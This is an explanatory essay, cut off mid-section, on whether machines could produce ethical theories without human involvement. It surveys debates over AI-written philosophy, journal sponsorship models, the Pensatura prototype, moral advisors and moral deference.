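# Fully Automated Ethics: Whether Machines Could Produce Moral Theories Without Us, and What Would Be Lost or Gained

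## What it would mean to automate ethics completely

Ethics is the part of philosophy that deals with how people ought to act and what is worth bringing about. Much of it consists of developing ethical theories, which are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong, or outcomes good or bad. For about two and a half thousand years, people have found the questions, argued about them, and tried to decide who had the better argument. In fully automated ethics, machines would do every step, from choosing the question to judging the answer, with no person taking part.

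People now take the prospect seriously mainly because of language models, which are AI systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran a detector over 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021. The share of text it flagged as machine-made rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. Linacre reported in *Philosophically speaking* (2026) that the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* had published an article knowing that an AI had written most of it. This is still some way from full automation, since somebody presumably chose the topics and somebody thought the results worth sending to a journal.

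### Neighbouring projects

Machine ethics, a term that dates from 1987, is the effort to make machines behave well. A driverless car that brakes for anything shaped like a pedestrian is a success in machine ethics, but it adds nothing to ethical theory. Lu (2026) uses much the same example in *Meta-ethics and AI* to argue that most so-called AI ethics is really the ethics of the designers, who choose the principles and build them in. A few programs have derived principles from examples, but designers usually finish the moral thinking before the machine starts. A system might also write excellent moral philosophy and still behave badly, as some people have.

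Lu reserves "AI's own ethics" for a system that derives moral principles, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Fully automated ethics requires a machine that can derive and revise principles, but not one that intends to act on them. Lu denies that current language models can even derive principles, partly because they work by predicting the next word. This is a weak reason by Lu's own standard, since Lu proposes in the same paper to judge a capacity by what a system can do rather than by the underlying process.

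Asking a machine for moral advice is different again. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth has already found the question and wants a verdict on one case. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), makes this distinction. Moore wrote that if A asks B which school to send his son to, B's answer is an ethical judgement, but no answer of that kind can form part of an ethical system. A system has to contain the general reasons from which such answers follow.

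Fully automated ethics is hardest to separate from AI that helps a human write ethics. At one end, AI does the work of an assistant. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg 2026) reports the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum's view that a writer may ask an AI for whatever it would be acceptable to ask of a human assistant, such as transcribing interviews, suggesting cuts or pushing back on a thesis. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect such supporting tools to change philosophy as much as writing did. At the other end is a system that philosophises "instead" of people, as AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* puts it.

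The amount of machine-written text is a poor guide to where a piece of work falls between those ends. Loi (2026) had models draft the passages of his paper *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* while he directed them, accepting or overriding their output "at every substantive turn". Although the models wrote most of the text, this is partial automation because Loi made the decisions.

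### One question, step by step

Suppose the question is how much the interests of future people count. Does a death in 2526 matter as much as a death this year?

Someone first has to raise a moral question by noticing that an ordinary practice, such as giving less weight to more distant costs, might be a mistake. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* treats this ability as a central test for machines. Ethics needs what the ethicist William May called a "corrective vision", and a system that handles every problem put to it may still never notice that something needs correcting.

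Cases and intuitions come next. A moral intuition is a judgement that seems true before anyone has argued for it. Suppose a company carelessly buries a drum of poison, which later leaks and kills a child. Most people feel that the company has done no less wrong if the leak comes in five hundred years than if it comes in ten.

Then someone builds a theory. One candidate gives everyone's interests equal weight, no matter when they live. Another discounts harms at a fixed annual rate *r*, so a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* as much as the same harm today.

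Both run into counterexamples. With *r* at 1% and *t* at 500, the weight is about 1/145, so preventing one death today would take priority over preventing 144 deaths in 2526. If humanity lasts, future people will vastly outnumber present ones, so equal weight could require everyone now alive to give up nearly everything for their sake. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects machines to be especially useful at this stage, because they can formalize published theories and search for counterexamples on a scale no human could match. He names decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) among the most promising areas, though most of ethics is less formal than either.

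After that, someone has to judge which theory is better, given that both have flaws. No experiment settles this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that the biggest part of the challenge for AI is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. Finally, people accept the winning theory and act on it, perhaps by changing the rate at which a government discounts future deaths.

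| Step | No automation | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A philosopher wonders whether discounting future deaths is a mistake | The philosopher types the question into a model | A system picks the question from many it has generated |
| Gathering intuitions and cases | The philosopher thinks up the leaking drum and consults colleagues | A model drafts two hundred variants and the philosopher keeps the troubling ones | A system writes the cases and supplies the verdicts |
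| Building a theory | The philosopher proposes equal weight | A model drafts several theories and the philosopher amends one | A system drafts and amends |
| Testing with counterexamples | Critics look for them | A model looks for them and people decide which ones count | Systems look for them and decide which ones count |
| Judging which theory is better | Philosophers weigh the costs of each | A model lists the costs and people weigh them | Systems weigh the costs and rank the theories |
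| Accepting it and acting on it | People change their minds, and maybe the budget | People do so after checking the model's work | Systems act on the theory, or people take it on trust |

The middle column covers a wide range. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype, Pensatura, that belongs well towards the right of that column. Pensatura's parts investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an overall answer. It also records each argument's premises and how they support the conclusion. Clay and his co-developer, Caleb Ontiveros, chose its first subject, philosophical questions about AI research, and Clay is asking philosophers to help set its aims and work out what would count as success.

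Some who welcome machine-written philosophy think people should always be the ones to judge it. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should assess a paper on its excellence, whoever or whatever wrote it. But they would require a human sponsor for every AI submission, and they don't want AI reviewers alone to review AI papers because they fear the results would drift away from anything human philosophers care about.

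The bottom row differs from the others. Machines could do everything down to the ranking of theories, and people would still have to decide whether to believe the finished theory.

### What "without human input" can mean

The phrase "without human input" covers at least three different conditions, and a system can meet one while failing the others.

In the weakest sense of complete automation, nobody picks topics, edits drafts or approves conclusions once the system is running. Achieving this is mostly routine engineering. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that current tools typically still need a person to write the first prompt, but that people can now largely automate this step too.

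A stronger condition is that no human-written text went into the training. Language models fail it because what they have learned about cruelty or promises comes overwhelmingly from things people wrote. Bentham's Bulldog counts this in their favour, since a model that learns from human data will probably pick up many human intuitions, and current models already describe pointless intense pain as bad. An essay from the Prindle Institute calls "AI-generated" work "still human-made" because AI depends on the people who mine rare earths and wire data centres. That may be a fair point about who deserves credit, but it's useless as a test of automation, since nothing has ever been automated by that standard. Even the condition about text is a strange one to insist on, because human philosophers also learn their ethics from other people.

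The strongest condition is that no human standard of success guides the system. The game of Go shows how this differs from the condition about text. As Lu recounts, the program AlphaGo first learned with human guidance, and its successors then found new strategies by playing against themselves. The self-taught programs did not need human games, but people had still defined what counts as winning. Ethics has no such rules that define success, so a system that taught itself ethics from nothing would need some way to tell a better theory from a worse one. If people supplied it, the system would still depend on them for its most important input.

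People do supply it for today's models. Human raters score answers, and developers use the scores to train the model towards the answers that raters prefer. Someone also had to decide what to write in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", as quoted in another Prindle Institute essay.

This condition also comes in degrees. Bentham's Bulldog describes a process in which human philosophers grade the first AIs for philosophical skill, those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. By the tenth generation no human is grading anything, but the standard still derives from the philosophers who graded the first.

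Today's language models, then, can at most do ethics without people taking part in the work. They still depend on human text and human standards. Fully automated ethics, as defined here, requires only that people take no part in the work. Whether its results would be independent of human opinion is a separate question about the text or the standards.

### Theories of right action, and theories about moral claims

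The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell* divides ethics into three branches. Normative ethics builds general theories of right and wrong, applied ethics addresses practical problems such as war or abortion, and metaethics studies what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them.

Two families of normative theory come up constantly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if, and because, it has the best consequences. On this view, the company should bury its drum safely if that leads to the best outcome over all the centuries it affects. On a duty-based theory, some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would lead to a better outcome, so the company must not poison anyone, even if the money it saved would do more good elsewhere. Philosophy Now's *How Machines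 Can Advance Ethics* gives the standard complaint against consequentialism, that it can justify sacrificing one person for a greater net good.

A common way of choosing between theories is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Someone might begin with a 1% discount and the judgement that the date of the child's death makes no difference. These clash, so they drop the discount. But equal weight then requires near-total sacrifice from the living, so they must either accept that sacrifice or limit what a theory may require of anyone. The process stops when nothing clashes any more. Bentham's Bulldog raises the worry that careful reflection may only make beliefs consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong if the starting judgements were wrong. Under full automation, a machine would supply those starting judgements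 as well as the principles.

The meaning of "wrong" in that worry depends on metaethics. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, discounting a child's death would be wrong even if everyone who ever lived approved of it. Moore was a realist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that people know the basic moral truths by direct insight, without inferring them from anything else.

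Constructivism is the view that moral truths are fixed by what agents would accept under some procedure of reasoning. A constructivist might say that discounting is wrong because people who didn't know which century they would live in would reject it. Expressivism is the view that moral claims express attitudes or commitments rather than describing moral facts. On this view, a person who calls discounting wrong is taking a stand against it.

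### What ethics is for

Whether automated ethics would be worth having depends on what people want from ethics in the first place. There are three main answers.

The first answer is that ethics is for finding moral truths. "The direct object of Ethics is knowledge and not practice," Moore wrote, and Russell (1910) agreed in *The Elements of Ethics*, arguing that propositions about practice are no more practical than propositions about gases are gaseous. This answer fits well with output-only evaluation, which means judging a piece of ethics by its arguments and conclusions alone, whoever or whatever made it.

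Another answer is that ethics is for guiding action. Clay wants Pensatura to provide "philosophy on demand", meaning high-quality judgement that arrives in time to inform a decision. His example is an AI laboratory that must decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests it has passed.

The third answer is that the value of ethics lies in the reasoning people do themselves. In November 2026 the philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut banned students from using AI in its courses for any purpose. Its policy, reprinted in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use* (Weinberg, 2026), describes philosophy as cultivating people's own abilities to think, reason and live ethically. Loi traces a related view from Socrates through Kierkegaard to Nietzsche. On this view, the inquirer's own engagement is part of philosophy, and a set of conclusions cannot replace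 that engagement.

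## The view that ethics is for finding moral truths

People who think that ethics is for finding moral truths have a short argument for welcoming machines into it:

1. Ethics aims at theories that are true, or at least well supported.
2. How well an argument supports a theory depends on its premises and its logic, whoever made it.
3. So machine-made ethics is worth as much as human-made ethics of equal quality.

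The claim about arguments is hard to deny. An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose someone argues that governments should stop discounting future deaths because the date of a death makes no moral difference. If that premise is true, the argument is good, and it doesn't get worse when readers learn that Claude wrote it. Even the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wants journals to reject AI-written submissions, grants that "a sound argument is a sound argument" (quoted in Daily Nous, *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, 2026).

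The claim about the aim of ethics is easier to attack. The conclusion follows only if truth, or good support, is the only thing that makes ethics worth having. Someone can agree that ethics aims at truth and still think, as Loi does, that the inquirer's engagement matters too.

### Where a claim comes from and what supports it

Philosophers of science distinguish between discovering a claim and justifying it. A chemist might get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but she would need experiments to show whether she was right.

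In *Publishing Robots*, Eva and colleagues rely on this distinction in a case they call Sleepwriting. Bob wakes in the night to find that he has written an excellent philosophy paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a cover letter explaining what happened, and the reviewers accept the paper before anyone reads the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to say that the journal should still publish it. They would say the same if Bob had produced the paper by hitting keys at random or throwing his laptop down the stairs. If papers produced in these ways are publishable, it's hard to see why a paper written by a language model wouldn't be.

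The usual comparisons are with medicine and mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Kaufman complains in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that his colleagues keep comparing philosophy to cancer research, where all that matters is whether the treatment works, or to mathematics, where a correct answer is correct whoever finds it. Matthew Braham, replying to Schwitzgebel at Daily Nous in the summer of 2026, asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or a convincing explanation of consciousness would still be worth reading if an AI had found it.

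These comparisons show that people can value a result without caring where it came from, but they are easy cases because the results can be checked without trusting the discoverer. Doctors can test a cancer drug by seeing whether patients who take it live longer, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. No clinical trial can test a moral theory, so readers have to judge for themselves whether its premises are true, and a clever bad argument can fool them.

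Schwitzgebel's case against AI-written papers starts from the difficulty that readers have limited time and often can't follow every detail outside their specialism, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. In his view, expert authorship provides such evidence, because an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities that the expert may not even be aware of. Someone who merely approves a model's draft adds much less.

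This is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it doesn't answer the argument for caring only about results. Schwitzgebel treats authorship as evidence of quality, which works only while human experts are better than the models. If machines came to write better moral philosophy than people, readers would have the same reason to skip the human papers. Dale Miller, another commenter, adds that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper.

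### Publishing machine-made philosophy

Eva and colleagues base their case on the view that the main purpose of journals is to spread excellent philosophy, where an excellent paper is original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. They assume for the sake of argument that AI can write one. They regard the other things journals do, such as helping universities decide whom to hire, as side effects. If editors accepted a brilliant paper and then learned that it would launch an undergraduate's career, they shouldn't change their decision.

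Under their Sponsorship Model, a person who wants to submit an AI's paper has to read it, check the citations and vouch for it. They also want to limit the number of AI papers submitted. A journal might review only a fixed number a year, let each philosopher sponsor only one, require three sponsors per paper, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year.

Most of the objections they consider are about side effects. They don't think people would stop doing philosophy if machines crowded them out of journals, since a few brilliant philosophers already crowd out everyone else, and chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players. Philosophers might lose their jobs for a while, they say, until universities learned to hire for teaching instead. They compare referees refusing to read machine-made papers to a boycott of left-handed authors, which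 would also be a practical problem for journals. Some may worry that nobody could hold a machine responsible for a bad paper, but they reply that the sponsor and the editors could answer for it, and that journals already publish the work of authors who have died.

The first of two deeper objections is that language models are bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because they produce statements without regard for whether they are true. Eva and colleagues accept this but deny that it matters. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a short paper that overturned the standard definition of knowledge. If he had written it only to get tenure, without caring whether it was correct, the journal would still have been right to publish it.

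The other is that a source with a record of making things up doesn't deserve a platform, even when it happens to get something right. News channels have good reason not to invite such sources. Eva and colleagues reply that viewers have to take a news report on trust, whereas readers can check the proof that a philosophy paper contains.

That reply works well for a counterexample but badly for surveying literatures too large for any human to read, which is one of the jobs they most look forward to giving AI. Neither a reader nor the sponsor can check a summary of three thousand papers without reading the papers, so the reader again has to trust the source.

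Eva and colleagues are also less committed to truth for its own sake than their argument suggests. They want humans to stay involved because "excellent philosophy articles are good for humans". Someone who cared only about finding moral truths wouldn't mind if AI philosophy drifted away from human concerns, as long as its conclusions were true.

A looser version of the Sponsorship Model already exists. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell are running an AI philosophy competition that autonomous agents can enter, but each entry needs a "human custodian" who gives a real name and email address. The custodian handles the submission but does not count as its author, and does not have to vouch for the essay, as a sponsor was meant to. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reports that an agent called Clips emailed him because it had written an essay and was having trouble with the custodian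 rule.

At journals, the model would depend on people admitting that a machine wrote their paper, which they have little reason to do. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, discusses how such an admission can harm an author's reputation, and a commenter at Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 academic papers disclosed any AI assistance. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that some journals have already been flooded with AI-generated submissions. A cap on sponsored papers would not limit AI-generated papers submitted without a sponsor.

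### Whether AI would speed up progress

Whether journals should print a machine's papers matters much less than whether machines would bring people closer to the truth. Clay and Ontiveros argue that they would, from six premises:

1. Philosophers with the right AI tools would be much better at finding alternatives to their positions, finding relevant literature, spotting errors, having new ideas, asking worthwhile questions and supporting claims with arguments.
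2. Philosophers who are much better at these tasks are much more likely to reach true views, or at least to get further towards them.
3. Philosophy makes progress when philosophers come to hold more true views, or get further towards them.
4. AI will probably be able to provide such tools within a decade.
5. The tools will probably be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them and think about how they should work.
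6. Philosophers should put effort into progress in proportion to how much they can increase it, at least insofar as they should be doing philosophy at all.

They conclude that philosophers ought to work on these tools now and use them as soon as they arrive.

Clay and Ontiveros's 2023 forecast has held up well. They expected tools that recommend and summarise literature, or map how philosophical claims bear on each other, within ten years. They were less sure about tools that turn ordinary arguments into formal logic and reason with them, and gave those "a good chance" by 2100. In November 2026, Clay reported that the prototype of their own system, Pensatura, already used the proof-checking program Lean on formalized arguments.

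The weak point is the word "errors". A tool can easily spot that discounting future deaths clashes with the belief that the date of a child's death makes no difference. That is an error in one sense, but finding it doesn't show a philosopher which belief to give up, and she might give up the true one. Clay and Ontiveros use a stronger sense, in which a step in reasoning is an error to the extent that it leads to falsehood. If tools could find errors of that kind, philosophers would obviously end up with more true views. But then the first premise is true only if a machine can tell true moral premises from false ones, and whether it can is the hardest question about automated ethics.

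Their definition of progress also does not fit full automation well. They say their concern is tools for human philosophers, not systems that do philosophy themselves. By that definition, a machine that produced a vast amount of correct moral theory would make no progress until some philosopher came to believe it, unless the machine itself counted as a philosopher.

Strohmaier goes further and expects AI systems to drive a significant share of philosophical research. He concedes that AI prose is often atrocious, that the systems tend to dwell on minor technical points, and that as of October 2026 he knew of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. He is optimistic because philosophical questions depend on each other. An answer in metaphysics may depend on the theory of meaning, or even on physics, and nobody can read all the relevant work. Machines can work through thousands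 of these connections at once without needing much originality.

From this he predicts that philosophy will become capital-intensive, with results depending heavily on money spent on equipment, as in particle physics. Capital has always given its owners free time to do philosophy. Now it could also buy the work itself, because there is always another counterexample to look for, and looking takes computing power.

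More computing power should produce more counterexamples, but it will produce better philosophy only if something can pick out the ones that matter. In mathematics, a proof checker does much of this, and Strohmaier accepts that the most promising areas of philosophy are those where machines can verify their results. In other areas, which include most of ethics, he expects AI to establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium", meaning that a person could hold them without inconsistency. Philosophers with enough computing power could therefore find out which moral theories are coherent and might still not know which of them is true.

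### What there is to gain

If machines could find moral truths, the most obvious gain would be speed. Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people do it by thinking, without physical experiments. A machine studying the ethics of discounting would not have to wait for trial results, as it would if it were studying a new drug.

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, quoted in News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), wrote that a model with a little human guidance can produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. He was exaggerating, but even if he were right, producing papers this fast would bring us closer to the truth about ethics only if the papers themselves were closer to it, and someone would still have to work out which ones to believe.

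Breadth might be worth more, because human philosophers specialise and miss things. Eva and colleagues expect AI to become very good at noticing when two authors are talking past each other, or when work in another field undermines a published argument. An ethicist writing about duties to future people may never have read the economists on discounting, but a machine could have read both literatures.

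The largest possible gain is the correction of moral errors. If future deaths matter as much as present ones, a government that discounts them will repeat the mistake in every decision with long-term effects. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humanity could lose nearly all of the future's potential value through errors like this, and sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Failing that, Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to get closer to the right answers than humans do. But if people built only the equivalent of an extremely sharp human philosopher, most of that value would probably still be lost, because such philosophers disagree about the hardest questions.

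Clay and Ontiveros hope for a more ordinary benefit. Academic work influences journalism, teaching and policy, and later academic work builds on it, so a few more truths each year could add up to a great deal over decades. They acknowledge that errors spread in the same way.

### Kaufman's objection from disagreement

Kaufman thinks all this rests on a mistake about what philosophy can deliver. In August 2026 he argued on the blog *Leiter Reports* that credible disagreement has persisted for millennia on every significant philosophical subject, and that refuted theories keep coming back. His examples include the disputes between moral realism and its rivals, and between duty-based ethics and consequentialism. He sees no sign in this record that philosophers will ever agree on a "pile of truths", so he thinks it makes no sense to value philosophy for adding to one. He also argues that philosophy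 is more like literature than science, and that machines lack the feelings ethics requires, but his argument from disagreement doesn't depend on either claim.

The disagreement is real, but less follows from it than Kaufman suggests, because a question can have a right answer that people never agree on. If philosophers split evenly among five incompatible theories, at least four-fifths of them are wrong, but the remaining fifth may well be right. Ross (2026), in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, accepts that any one philosopher is unlikely to be in the right camp, but offers the consolation that someone in the wrong camp may still contribute to progress.

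The objection is stronger against Clay and Ontiveros, who treat agreement as a sign of truth. They say that if able, unbiased philosophers who can talk to each other still disagree widely over a long period, they have probably not gained many true views. By that standard, two thousand years of ethics seems to have found few moral truths. The best defence is that philosophers have not been unbiased or well informed. According to one reply to Kaufman, mediocre research and clever contrarianism produce much of the apparent disagreement, and AI might one day help people to ignore both.

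#### Settled questions leave philosophy

The philosopher David Wallace replied that Kaufman's record leaves out the successes. Philosophers used to argue about whether matter is made of atoms, what motion is, and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Once people could make progress on these questions, the questions became part of physics and biology, and people stopped calling them philosophy. Anyone who looks only at what is still called philosophy will therefore find only unsettled questions.

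This is a good answer to the general claim that philosophical questions never get settled. It is less convincing for ethics, because observation and experiment mostly settled the questions in Wallace's examples, and no experiment can show whether future deaths matter less. Wallace himself says that Kaufman has a better case in the more humanistic parts of philosophy.

#### The rejection of slavery

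Wallace offers two moral examples. People used to believe that chattel slavery was good and that rape was mainly a property crime against husbands and fathers. He is inclined to count the rejection of each belief as a permanent addition to the pile of known truths.

Kaufman answered that philosophers don't deserve the credit, and that the consensus could reverse. The second point shows little, because if most people came to approve of slavery again, a moral realist would say that they had forgotten something true. Similarly, lemons cured scurvy throughout the nineteenth century, even though the British navy, which was using them successfully in 1800, had lost track of why they worked by 1900.

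How much credit ethical theory deserves for ending slavery matters more for automated ethics. Aristotle defended slavery, and its opponents included rebels, preachers and politicians as well as philosophers. If ethical theory did little to end slavery, a machine that produced the right theory a century earlier might not have ended it any sooner. The end of slavery is good evidence that moral progress happens, but much weaker evidence that producing more theory faster would bring more of it.

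#### Results about which arguments fail

A.B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophy accumulates results even if it doesn't settle which theory is right. Philosophers know which versions of each theory fail, and why.

Ethics has plenty of results that will hold however the larger debate goes. One concerns average utilitarianism, the theory that one outcome is better than another if people are better off on average. If a million people are in torment, each with a wellbeing of −100, and another million are added in slightly milder torment, at −90, the average rises to −95. Anyone who wants to keep the theory has to accept that the world has improved, although the only change is that a million more people are suffering terribly.

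Another philosopher in the thread claims to have listed 200 truths that philosophers largely agree on and that are elementary to them but not to outsiders. Another commenter expects AI to find many small truths, such as that a view has an unexpected consequence or that two views are incompatible. Jimenez-Cordero thinks machines are bound to excel at this because much of the work is trying one objection after another until one works.

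This is the best of the replies, partly because Kaufman need not reject it. He later wrote that philosophy does make progress, though not the kind many philosophers imagine. But the reply also gives up much of what made moral truth sound worth automating, because the commenter who hopes for small truths expects a finished philosophy to look like a collection of mathematical systems, in which the answers depend on the starting assumptions.

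Philosophy can be judged by its output alone even after that concession. Wallace suggested dropping the talk of piles and asking whether a philosophical work's value lies mostly in the product or in the process of making it. His example is *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, which influenced many readers who never met Dennett. If its value lies in its effect on them, a machine could in principle write something as valuable, although Wallace thinks machines definitely can't yet and doesn't expect them to soon.

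A machine that only worked out the consequences of every ethical theory would still be useful. A government setting its discount rate could use it to find out exactly what each rate commits it to, but the government would still have to choose a rate.

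## The view that ethics is for guiding action, and whether people could act on a machine's conclusions

Aristotle would have seen little use in a machine that only produced moral truths. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that we study virtue in order to become good, and that the study would be useless if it only taught us what virtue is. Moore held nearly the opposite view, that the direct object of ethics is knowledge.

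The modern version of Aristotle's view is that an ethical theory is valuable because it improves decisions. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney from a donor who had died in a car crash. He was groggy, he had no time to look at charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. Even a perfect theory of fair allocation wouldn't have helped him if it had been published a month later, or if he first had to work out how each choice would affect everyone in the long run. The philosopher Holly Smith's book *Making Morality Work* (2018) is about what moral theories can offer people who lack the facts they need to apply them.

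A surgeon with one donor kidney and several patients who need it must choose who gets it, even if ethicists haven't settled how to choose. Suppose one moral theory is true but takes a year to apply to each case, while another contains mistakes but identifies the right patient in time in nineteen cases out of twenty. Someone who wants only moral knowledge should prefer the true theory, but most patients would prefer the other one, and it would be hard to argue that they had misunderstood what ethics is for.

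On this view automation looks very attractive. Philosophers are few and slow, and none of them is on call overnight, but a machine could be. It wouldn't have to settle the dispute between consequentialism and duty-based ethics to be useful, because it would only have to improve on the decision that someone such as a tired surgeon would make without it.

This argument fits poorly with Aristotle's own account of virtue. He thought an act was fully virtuous only if the person knew what they were doing, chose the act for its own sake and acted from a settled character. A surgeon who reads a name off a screen may do the right thing without becoming a better person. Machines look well suited to getting people to do the right thing, but it's much less clear that they can make anyone good.

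### Philosophy on demand

Pensatura is the most direct attempt so far to build a machine for this purpose. Clay and Ontiveros had left such systems out of their earlier argument because they thought them a long way off, but by November 2026 Clay had decided that he and Ontiveros had not been optimistic enough. He now wants Pensatura to produce work good enough to challenge the best philosophers working on a question, at a speed no human team could sustain.

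The most interesting part of the design is that Pensatura's record treats the step from an argument's premises to its conclusion as a separate claim, which can have its own grounds and objections. Philosophers often leave readers to work this step out for themselves. The argument against discounting, for example, has the premise that the date of a death makes no moral difference. A critic might accept this premise and still say that governments should discount, because nobody can be sure that today's spending will prevent a death in 2526. A record of this kind can include that as an objection to the step from premise to conclusion.

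The system also keeps rival readings of its sources and distinguishes what an author argued from improvements Pensatura has made. Later inquiries can use, challenge or extend the stored work. If someone refutes a premise, people who relied on a conclusion should be able to check whether it depended on that premise.

The proof checker, Lean, only checks whether the steps in a formalized argument are valid. It will pass a valid argument with a monstrous premise, and it can't check whether the formal version means the same as the English one. Pensatura has a separate system for assessing probabilities, which matters because doubts about premises add up quickly. If an argument has five independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

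All this takes a lot of computing. Clay reports that the prototype processes about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and he expects hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027.

Weinberg, who published Clay's account, has doubts about the "answer-based conception of philosophy" behind the project. This is a weak objection if ethics is for guiding action, since a laboratory that has to decide how much authority to give an AI system needs an answer. Speed creates a bigger problem. A manager who needs a decision by Friday will read the summary and trust it instead of reading a record built from billions of tokens, however well organised that record is.

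### Advisers that start from people's own values

Some philosophers have proposed machines that would require much less trust, because people would supply the values. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal that Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu made in 2018. Users would tell the software their moral commitments, and it would gather the relevant facts and work out which act best fitted those commitments. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It would also have a few fixed limits, such as never recommending theft or killing. A user who wanted to be more altruistic might learn that this meant giving away most of her disposable income. She could then give it away or reconsider how altruistic she wanted to be.

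Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To help decide who gets a kidney, researchers would survey people about which features of a patient matter, such as age or the number of dependents, and train a model on their judgements. A surgeon making the decision at 3 a.m. could then consult a prediction closer to his own best judgement than what he could manage at that hour.

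Liu and colleagues object that people don't have a stable set of values to enter. What someone cares about shifts with the framing of a question, recent experience and the people around them, and they are never free of bias and able to state their "true" values. This is a serious problem for an adviser meant to follow one person through life, but less so for the surgeon, who wants to get rid of shifts caused by tiredness and favouritism.

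A more basic limitation is that these advisers mostly help people apply values they already have. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish three faults people might want to correct: failing to live up to their values, misjudging what their values require in a particular case, and holding mistaken basic values. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser helps most with the second. Unless its fixed limits prevented it, it could help a slaveholder apply his values more consistently. Predicting impartial judgements might do better, but only because the researchers have decided that impartiality matters.

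Fully automated ethics could go further and tell people that their values are wrong. Then they would have to decide whether to believe it.

### A verdict that nobody can follow

Suppose that when people have worked out the answer to a moral question, a machine has nearly always reached it first. The machine now concludes that keeping pets is wrong. Its argument is forty thousand pages long, no philosopher can follow it past page two hundred, and every summary leaves out something essential. Should people stop keeping pets?

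A dog owner might first ask how likely the machine's verdict that keeping pets is wrong is to be true. Suppose she had thought there was a 5% chance that it is wrong, and that the machine correctly judges 95% of wrong practices and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 2,000 practices that look this innocent, 100 would be wrong, and the machine would condemn 95 of them. It would also condemn 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Half of the practices it condemned would be wrong, so she should now think there is a 50% chance that keeping pets is wrong.

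An even chance is usually enough to act on. If there were an even chance that a hobby seriously wronged somebody, most people would think they ought to give it up, or at least, in this case, not buy another dog. The same arithmetic gives some protection against absurd verdicts. If the owner had put the chance that torturing children was fine at one in a million, and the machine concluded that it was, the chance would rise only to about one in fifty thousand.

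So if ethics is for getting people to do the right thing, it seems they should stop. But many philosophers think something has gone wrong with a person who stops for this reason. They worry about moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because a trusted source says so, without seeing for oneself why it is true.

#### Why deference seems odd

Sarah McGrath set out the problem in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Nobody is surprised when a man says he has no idea why he shouldn't mix two medicines but that his pharmacist told him not to. If he says he has no idea why eating meat is wrong but that his friend told him it was, he sounds strange. McGrath thinks this is a puzzle for moral realists in particular, because if there are moral facts, it isn't obvious why people shouldn't take them on trust from experts, as they do with facts about medicines.

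Part of the explanation may be that moral experts are hard to identify. People can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but they can check a supposed moral expert only against their own moral judgements, which are what they wanted help with. This difficulty applies fully to machines. The pets example avoids it by assuming a good record, but that record covers only questions that people could eventually answer for themselves, and it may be a poor guide to questions they could never answer.

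#### Hills on moral understanding

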